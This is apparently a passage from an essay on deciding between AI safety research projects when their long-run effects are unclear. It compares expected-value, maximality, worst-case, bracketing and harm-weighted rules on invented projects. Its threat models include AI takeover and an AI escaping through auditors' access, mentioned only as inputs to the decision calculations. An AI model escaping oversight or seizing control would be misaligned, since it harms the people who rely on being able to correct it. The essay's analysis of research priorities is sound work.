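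Whether the incident should change Ben's mind depends on how likely he would have thought it under each threat model. Suppose he would have given such an incident a 60% chance if the main danger is misaligned takeover, 40% if it is a seizure of power, and 50% if it is earlier deployment. The technique's expected value then rises from −1.9 to −0.4, and he still rejects the technique. If the 60% had been 70%, the expected value would be about +0.3 and he would approve the technique.

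Such probabilities are hard to estimate honestly after the event, because almost everyone can find a reason why their theory predicted it. Ana and Ben should write down their probabilities beforehand for a described class of incidents, and decide what would count as one. The METR question shows how much the description matters. One skeptic pointed out that systems might have all three abilities only barely, and that a finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

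An incident can also change how much a project is worth. If it persuades ten other groups to start work on the same technique, Ana's contribution will speed up the technique's development by less than she expected, and the value she places on her project will fall toward zero. She might then reasonably choose another project without changing her mind about the threat.

Some concerned participants became less worried in the spring of 2023 in response to events. One lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because the public and leading figures in the field had begun to take the danger seriously. Another went from 25% to 20%. Yet when asked about specific policies, concerned participants often said that their adoption would hardly change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues consider these answers inconsistent with how some of the group behaved. If people can't reliably predict what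 would change their minds, a list of cruxes may leave out the ones that matter most.

### Mapping the whole argument

Ana and Ben's map covers one project. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to map the wider argument about how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Such a map can show that two claims depend on the same assumption, so that people don't count it twice. It can also show which later steps an early disagreement affects.

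*Big Picture AI Safety* mentions MTAIR as an attempt to learn the field's views from its literature, but points out that many of those views exist only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations. Its interviews were meant to reach these unwritten views by asking participants which research direction would reduce existential risk most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire. Participants often interpreted the questions differently, so putting their answers on one map would have required some guesswork about what they meant. A handful disagreed with the exercise because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of how their work would help.

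A shared map also assumes that people divide the problem in the same way. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that people who disagree often see the world differently, so comparing their answers to a common list of questions can miss why they disagree. It describes one alternative, borrowing the structure of another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities.

For example, Ben might first ask whether people will lose control of powerful AI, and then, if they don't, whether a small group will use it to seize power. Ana has never divided the problem this way. If she answers 50% and 90%, she gets a 50% chance of misaligned takeover and a 45% chance of a seizure of power, and the technique is worth +1.4 instead of +3.5. She would still approve of it, but she would learn that her confidence depended partly on how she had divided the problem.

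### One undecided person and two who disagree

The undecided researcher, who began with credences of 45%, 45% and 10%, can be swayed by weaker evidence than Ana or Ben can. An observation that is only 1.22 times as likely if the main danger is something other than misaligned takeover brings the technique's expected value to zero. A crux that closes 5% of the gap between two camps might change this researcher's verdict.

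The concerned participant in the METR example would lower their probability of AI catastrophe from 22.9% to 19.4% if there were no finding by 2030. This is equivalent to updating on an observation about 1.23 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The figure doesn't apply directly to the technique, because the participant was comparing catastrophe with no catastrophe. But evidence of that strength against misaligned takeover would be just enough to make the undecided researcher reject the technique, and it would not change Ana's verdict.

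The drawback of this sensitivity is that the researcher might change their mind after one incident, change it back after the next, and abandon several half-finished projects. They would do better to use the map to choose a question to study, and to decide in advance how much evidence would be enough, than to react to each piece of evidence separately.

Two people who disagree may get more from a map of their cruxes by changing the project than by trying to persuade each other. The study of unintended goals, worth +10, −1 and −1, has an expected value of +5.6 by Ana's credences and +2.3 by Ben's, so they can work on it together without agreeing on which catastrophe is coming. If they still want to pursue the technique, they could address Ben's crux by looking for a version that would be of little use to people trying to seize power.

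## When to leave a project alone

Leaving a project alone also has unknown consequences, so it isn't necessarily the cautious choice for a researcher who can't tell whether the project helps or harms. Someone else may do the project, perhaps less carefully, and the researcher will do something else with the time.

The figures so far leave out the second of these effects, because they compare each project with an alternative that doesn't affect AI. Suppose a researcher who drops the technique would take a job making chatbots more powerful, and that job is worth −2 in expectation. Dropping the technique then loses 2.8. If the researcher would instead work on the study of unintended goals, dropping the technique gains 3.15.

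DiGiovanni's argument also applies to doing nothing, so the technique's unclear effects are not enough reason to leave it alone.

### Best guesses and sets of guesses

Someone with precise credences should abstain if the project's expected value is negative, or if waiting for an answer is worth more than acting now. Doubt about the sign is not in itself a reason to abstain. The colleague who calculated −3.7 for the technique should therefore stay away, but the researcher whose estimate is +0.8 should go ahead unless a useful answer is on its way.

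Maximality, by contrast, permits an option unless some alternative is better under every probability function in the set. When the untrusted share of credence is 20%, the technique's expected value runs from −1.0 to +2.6, so the researcher may either go ahead or abstain. Cluelessness alone never requires either choice on this view, and the researcher can decide based on other values, such as keeping a promise to a collaborator.

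Maximality requires abstention when a project is worse than abstaining under every probability function. Suppose someone invents a method for removing an AI system's ability to refuse its operator's orders. If the main danger is misaligned takeover, the method is worth +2 because it makes the system a little easier to correct. It is worth −9 if the main danger is a seizure of power, and −1 if the main danger is earlier deployment. Its expected value is −3.25, and no probability function makes that value positive unless the untrusted share is above 62%.

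### Worst-case rules

A more cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If abstaining counts as zero, the researcher should leave the technique alone, because its lowest expected value is −1.0. The study of unintended goals is better than abstaining, because its lowest expected value is +3.0.

But abstaining counts as zero only because we measure everything else against it. A catastrophe may still happen if the researcher abstains. To apply the rule to outcomes, suppose that without the technique a misaligned takeover is worth −100, a seizure of power −60 and earlier deployment −20. With the technique, they are worth −90, −68 and −21. The lowest expected value is now −79.2 for abstaining and −76.6 for going ahead, so the rule favors the technique.

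| What the rule compares | Abstaining | Going ahead | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences from the baseline | 0 | −1.0 | Abstain |
| Outcomes, if misaligned takeover is the worst | −79.2 | −76.6 | Go ahead |
| Outcomes, if a seizure of power is the worst | −79.2 | −80.2 | Abstain |

The last row swaps the −100 and the −60. Worst-case reasoning therefore supports abstaining if we treat the baseline as safe, or if the technique worsens the catastrophe we most want to avoid. Someone who thinks nothing could be worse than misaligned takeover can't use this reasoning to justify abstaining.

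Another cautious rule compares how much each choice could lose relative to the other. Going ahead with the technique could lose 1.0 in expectation, and abstaining could lose 2.6, so this rule favors going ahead. In Aldred and Tremlett's report on the cluelessness competition, one judge suggested developing a rule of this kind, but noted that it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

### Bracketing

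Most donors who have no idea how their gift will affect the distant future still think they should buy bednets. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) turns this intuition into a rule that one should set aside the effects one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. The competition essay by Impartial Partially defends one version of this rule.

In their example, a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation is worth 10 to a child it saves, and a gift to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 to another child. Either gift may also affect future generations, for whom the future is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. Suppose the chance of running out is 30% after the gift to Make-A-Wish and anywhere from 20% to 80% after the gift to the malaria charity. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%, but the malaria gift could then never be the better one for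 future generations, and there would be nothing to be clueless about.)

The gift to Make-A-Wish has a total expected value of 6, and the malaria gift has one anywhere from −60 to +30, so maximality permits both. A donor who brackets ignores the effects on future generations, because it is unclear which gift is better for them. Without those effects, the malaria gift has an expected value of 10 and the Make-A-Wish gift 1, so the donor buys the bednets.

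The simplest way to bracket is person by person, but this can favor an act that is certain to do less good. Suppose we have no idea whether some statement is true. Act A gives 1 unit of good to Carla, plus 10 to Dev if the statement is true or 10 to Emma if it is false. Act B gives 20 to Emma if the statement is true or 20 to Dev if it is false. B always does 20 units of good and A always does 11. But we can't say which act is better for Dev or which is better for Emma, so we set Dev and Emma aside and favor A because it is better for Carla.

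Kollin and colleagues prefer a version that avoids this. It is based on the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, one act is clearly at least as good as the other. In this case the largest group is everyone, so the rule favors B. If there are several such groups and the better act differs between them, the rule gives no verdict.

Even the improved version can favor a first act over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first, because each comparison sets aside different people. Someone who thinks ahead through a series of such choices might trade what they have for a slightly worse version of it. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues first discard any plan that involves choosing something clearly worse overall, then bracket only among the rest. They suspect their solution will sometimes fail to recommend gathering information when that seems required. A commenter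 on a forum post about the theory, also titled *Bracketing Cluelessness*, pointed out that the value of information can be one of the effects that bracketing sets aside.

Philosophers also disagree about whether bracketing makes sense at all. Brian Hedden argues that when it is unclear which act is better for someone, the reasons on the two sides are not exactly balanced, so a small benefit to somebody else needn't settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a view of reasons they reject. The reply is fair, but it leaves their view resting mainly on the intuition about cases like the bednets.

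DiGiovanni himself has doubts, because the verdict depends on how we group the effects. A donor could consider only the child that the bednets clearly save, or only some enormous happy future that they clearly make less likely by possibly raising the risk of extinction.

Bracketing leads to strange conclusions about the technique. If the untrusted share is below 9%, the technique is clearly good overall, so there is nothing to set aside. Above 9%, it might help or harm nearly everyone. Suppose the researcher could instead take a job that would certainly save ten people. The comparison is clear for those ten, so under bracketing the researcher should abstain from the technique and take the job. Without such a job, the decision may depend on something trivial. Kollin and colleagues suggest that we may need to treat short periods of a person's life separately. The technique's clearest effect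 might then be to make chatbots more convenient next year, and the decision to release it would depend on that effect even though the technique could also help a dictator.

They also mention setting aside possible situations instead of people. This wouldn't help here, because the researcher knows what the technique is worth under each threat model and is unsure only about which one is true.

### A stronger duty not to harm

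Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that harming one person is harder to justify than failing to give an equal benefit to another. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide can reach them only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must not do it, even though the five will die.

One version of this view compares the size of the benefit with the size of the harm. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* describes it as forbidding killing one person to save three but permitting killing one to save billions. The technique's expected good is only 1.2 times its expected harm, so anyone who rejects killing one to save three should probably reject the technique too. If harm counts five times as much as good, the technique is worth −14, while the study of unintended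 goals is still worth +1.75.

A researcher might reply that the people who seized power would be responsible for any harm, and that another group would have published the technique anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, reject a similar excuse. They imagine an arms trader who knows that if he doesn't sell weapons to a brutal dictator, a less scrupulous competitor will. They think the trader should still refuse. If they are right, an alignment project that someone else would do anyway matters less in an expected value calculation, but that may not excuse the harm. The researcher's position is still better than the arms trader's, because the trader knows what the weapons are for, while the researcher thinks a seizure of power probably isn't the main danger.

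MacAskill and Mogensen mainly aim to show that absurd consequences follow if the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. Driving to the supermarket, like helping the old lady across the road, eventually changes which children are born. Some of those children will cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and others will prevent accidents. The driver has no more reason to expect to cause deaths than to prevent them. But if causing a death counts for more than saving a life, the unforeseeable effects count against the trip. They are so much larger than the foreseeable ones that the benefit of buying groceries can't outweigh them. The same reasoning applies to almost anything a person does, so it implies that people should do as little as possible.

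They compare this to shaking a sealed box that holds two enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and whoever shakes the box gets a dollar. Most people who accept a stronger duty not to harm than to help would refuse to shake it.

Whether we can ignore an unlikely effect depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of a button that might kill one person, with a probability just low enough to ignore. If the button might instead kill a million people with the same probability, we would surely have to reconsider. We therefore can't dismiss distant effects just because they are too unlikely to foresee.

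MacAskill and Mogensen also reject the excuse that an act is acceptable if it leaves no one's prospects worse. Suppose a town could buy a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town might be safer in expectation, but MacAskill and Mogensen think most people would still find the purchase wrong. If so, a researcher can't justify the technique just on the grounds that it makes everyone a little safer in expectation.

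The Paralysis Argument is a serious problem for the stronger duty as a complete moral theory, but less of a problem for a researcher choosing between two jobs, who will drive to work and change other people's journeys either way. If the unforeseeable harms are equally likely in both jobs, they cancel out even if we count each one five times. Only the harms that the researcher has specific reasons to expect then count against the technique.

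The published version of *The Paralysis Argument* instead recommends accepting a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long term. A clueless researcher can't follow this advice, because they don't know which projects improve the long-term future.

### Studying first

A researcher can often study the question before choosing whether to go ahead or abstain, an option that all of these positions leave out. Suppose the 80% test for misaligned takeover takes no time and has no side effects. The table shows the expected values when the untrusted share is 20%.

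| Where the untrusted share goes | Publish the technique now | Publish only after a favorable result |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| Seizure of power by people | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Earlier deployment | +0.4 | +2.2 |

Abstaining is worth zero in every row, so testing first is better than both abstaining and publishing now under every function in the set. Testing first also passes the worst-case test against a safe baseline, and it is acceptable to someone who counts harm up to 4.9 times as heavily as good. The researcher can therefore decide to test first while still clueless about the technique.

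Waiting weakens this result. Suppose another group will publish in six months. If the test takes one month, testing first is still better than publishing now under every function. If it takes two months, publishing now is better under the function most favorable to the technique (2.64 versus 2.59 for testing first), so neither option is better under every function. Testing first is still better than abstaining.

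DiGiovanni argues that even learning is not clearly good. Suppose someone spends an evening thinking about which projects could survive unforeseen consequences instead of thinking about virtue ethics. This may change which projects come to mind later, and the person may try one that is worse than what they would have done by default. Saving money for later can also backfire, because other people may copy the decision and miss an urgent opportunity.

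*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a forum reply to DiGiovanni, argues that this is implausible. If people could in principle learn enough to stop being clueless about some class of projects, it seems strange that trying to learn would be no better justified than acting at random. Learning can go wrong in any subject, and according to the reply there is no apparent reason why helping everyone impartially should be the only one where nobody can tell whether trying to learn is worthwhile.

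The reply also concedes that knowledge takes time to acquire and that new information can make imprecise credences less precise, an effect called dilation. For example, suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight, and we have no idea whether some statement is true. Our credence in heads is 50%. The friend then truthfully tells us that the coin landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Our credence in heads now has to match our credence in the statement, which could be almost anything. Someone with imprecise credences might even pay to avoid hearing this before betting on the coin.

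But dilation doesn't affect the 80% test when the untrusted share is 20%, because testing first is better than abstaining under every function. Side effects would change that only if their expected harm were about 2.0. A year of private study is unlikely to cause that much harm, unless the researcher has a specific reason to expect it. DiGiovanni's objection is stronger against learning that involves building more powerful systems, recruiting people or publishing the results.

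DiGiovanni accepts that these cautious steps would have practical consequences if someone could justify them. A person who agrees that most projects are incomparable, but thinks it is clearly good to save resources until more is known, should save them. This exception doesn't justify continuing with the other projects.

### Keeping options open

Delaying publication has an advantage over deciding never to publish. A researcher who waits can still publish the technique later, but publication can't be undone. If two choices look equally good today and only one is reversible, the reversible one is usually better for someone who expects to learn more. But this option lasts only until the other group publishes, and after six months there will be nothing left to decide.

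Karnofsky has argued that "keeping options open" is a poor guide in policy, because giving a government an option isn't neutral when nobody knows how the government will use it. A system that lets a government shut down any AI model preserves the option of stopping a misaligned one, but it also gives the government power over every AI company, which is dangerous if the government is trying to seize control. The same problem arises when a researcher hands an unpublished technique to a company's leaders and lets them decide what to do with it.

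Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded the AI safety training programme ML4Good, uses option value to defend work on preventing extinction. In a forum discussion, he separated the question of whether we can make extinction less likely from the question of whether doing so is good. He argued that we can answer the second without estimating the value of the whole future, because extinction ends all option value, whereas survivors can still correct earlier mistakes. He added that he was uncertain about the argument.

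His point is a good reason to worry more about extinction than about a temporary dictatorship. If it led the researcher to double the technique's benefit under misaligned takeover from 10 to 20, the expected value would rise to +5.3 and the break-even shift to 19 points. But obedient AI might let a dictatorship last indefinitely, and people under it might be unable to correct anything. Survival is also less valuable as an option if the survivors are likely to use it badly. Even if preventing extinction is clearly good, the researcher still has to know that the project would make extinction less likely.

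### Projects that fail in different ways

Instead of waiting, the researcher could add a second project that does well where the technique does badly. Suppose it is an auditing method that lets outsiders check whom a company's AI systems really obey. It is worth +9 if the main danger is a seizure of power, but −5 if the main danger is misaligned takeover, because giving outsiders access to the company's systems makes it easier for a dangerous one to escape.

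| | Technique | Auditing method | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | +10 | −5 | +5 |
| Seizure of power by people | −8 | +9 | +1 |
| Earlier deployment | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Expected value at 45%, 45%, 10% | +0.8 | +1.8 | +2.6 |
| Break-even shift | 4.4 points | 13 points | 43 points |
| Untrusted share at which the sign becomes indeterminate | 9% | 26% | 72% |

The expected values of the two projects add up, but the combination is much less sensitive to credences than either project is alone. Someone who is clueless about each project alone can therefore be confident that doing both is good. The researcher doesn't have to do both personally. If many other people are already making AI more obedient, working on the auditing method may offset some of the effect of their work.

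This depends on both projects succeeding. If the auditing method has a 50% chance of working and no effect if it fails, the pair is worth +7.5, −3.5 and −1, and its sign becomes indeterminate at an untrusted share of 33% instead of 72%. The projects could also interfere with each other. If the technique makes systems good at following an order to deceive auditors, the two values in the second row can't simply be added.

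Hedging also gives up some value when time is limited. If the researcher has one year and each project's value is proportional to the time spent on it, spending half a year on each is worth +1.3, compared with +1.8 for a full year on the auditing method. Someone with precise credences who cares only about expected value would spend the whole year on auditing.

### Robustly positive is not the same as best

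A project is robustly positive if it is better than doing nothing under every function in the set. When the untrusted share is 50%, half a year on each project is robustly positive, with an expected value between +0.4 and +1.9. A full year on the auditing method is not, since its expected value is between −1.6 and +5.4.

Dividing the year is better than doing nothing, but that would settle the choice only if the researcher had no other option. The researcher could also work only on auditing. Dividing the year is better than that by 3.5 under the function that gives the most credence to misaligned takeover, but worse by 4.5 under the one that gives the most to a seizure of power. Since neither plan is better under every function, maximality permits both.

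DiGiovanni also points out that a project can stop being robustly positive if it prevents someone else from doing an uncertain one. Suppose a small project is worth +0.5 under each threat model, but hiring for it draws a colleague away from the technique, which nobody else will then develop. The small project's values become −9.5, +8.5 and +1.5. Persuading a colleague not to develop the technique is therefore as much of a gamble as developing it.

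### Where the positions agree

The table applies each position to three of the invented projects. In all three cases, the untrusted share is 20%, there is no quick way to learn more, and the researcher would otherwise do something that doesn't affect AI.

| Position | Technique | Study of unintended goals | Method for removing refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise expected value | Go ahead | Go ahead | Abstain |
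| Maximality | Either | Go ahead | Abstain |
| Worst case, with a safe baseline | Abstain | Go ahead | Abstain |
| Bracketing | Depends on the clear effects | Go ahead | Abstain |
| Harm counted five times | Abstain | Go ahead | Abstain |

All five positions advise against the method for removing refusals because its expected value is negative under every function in the set. Further study is unlikely to change this, since the expected value would still be slightly negative after a favorable result from the 80% test. Abstaining would be harder to justify if the researcher's other work were more harmful, or if another group were about to release a worse version and the researcher could prevent that by publishing first.

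Because the technique's sign is indeterminate, whether to pursue it depends on which position one takes. Someone who trusts their best guess can go ahead, while someone with a strong duty not to harm should stay away. If several groups can each release the technique on their own, the group with the most optimistic estimate is likely to decide for everyone, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. In that case, a best guess as close to zero as +0.8 is a weak reason to publish, even for someone who would normally act on it.
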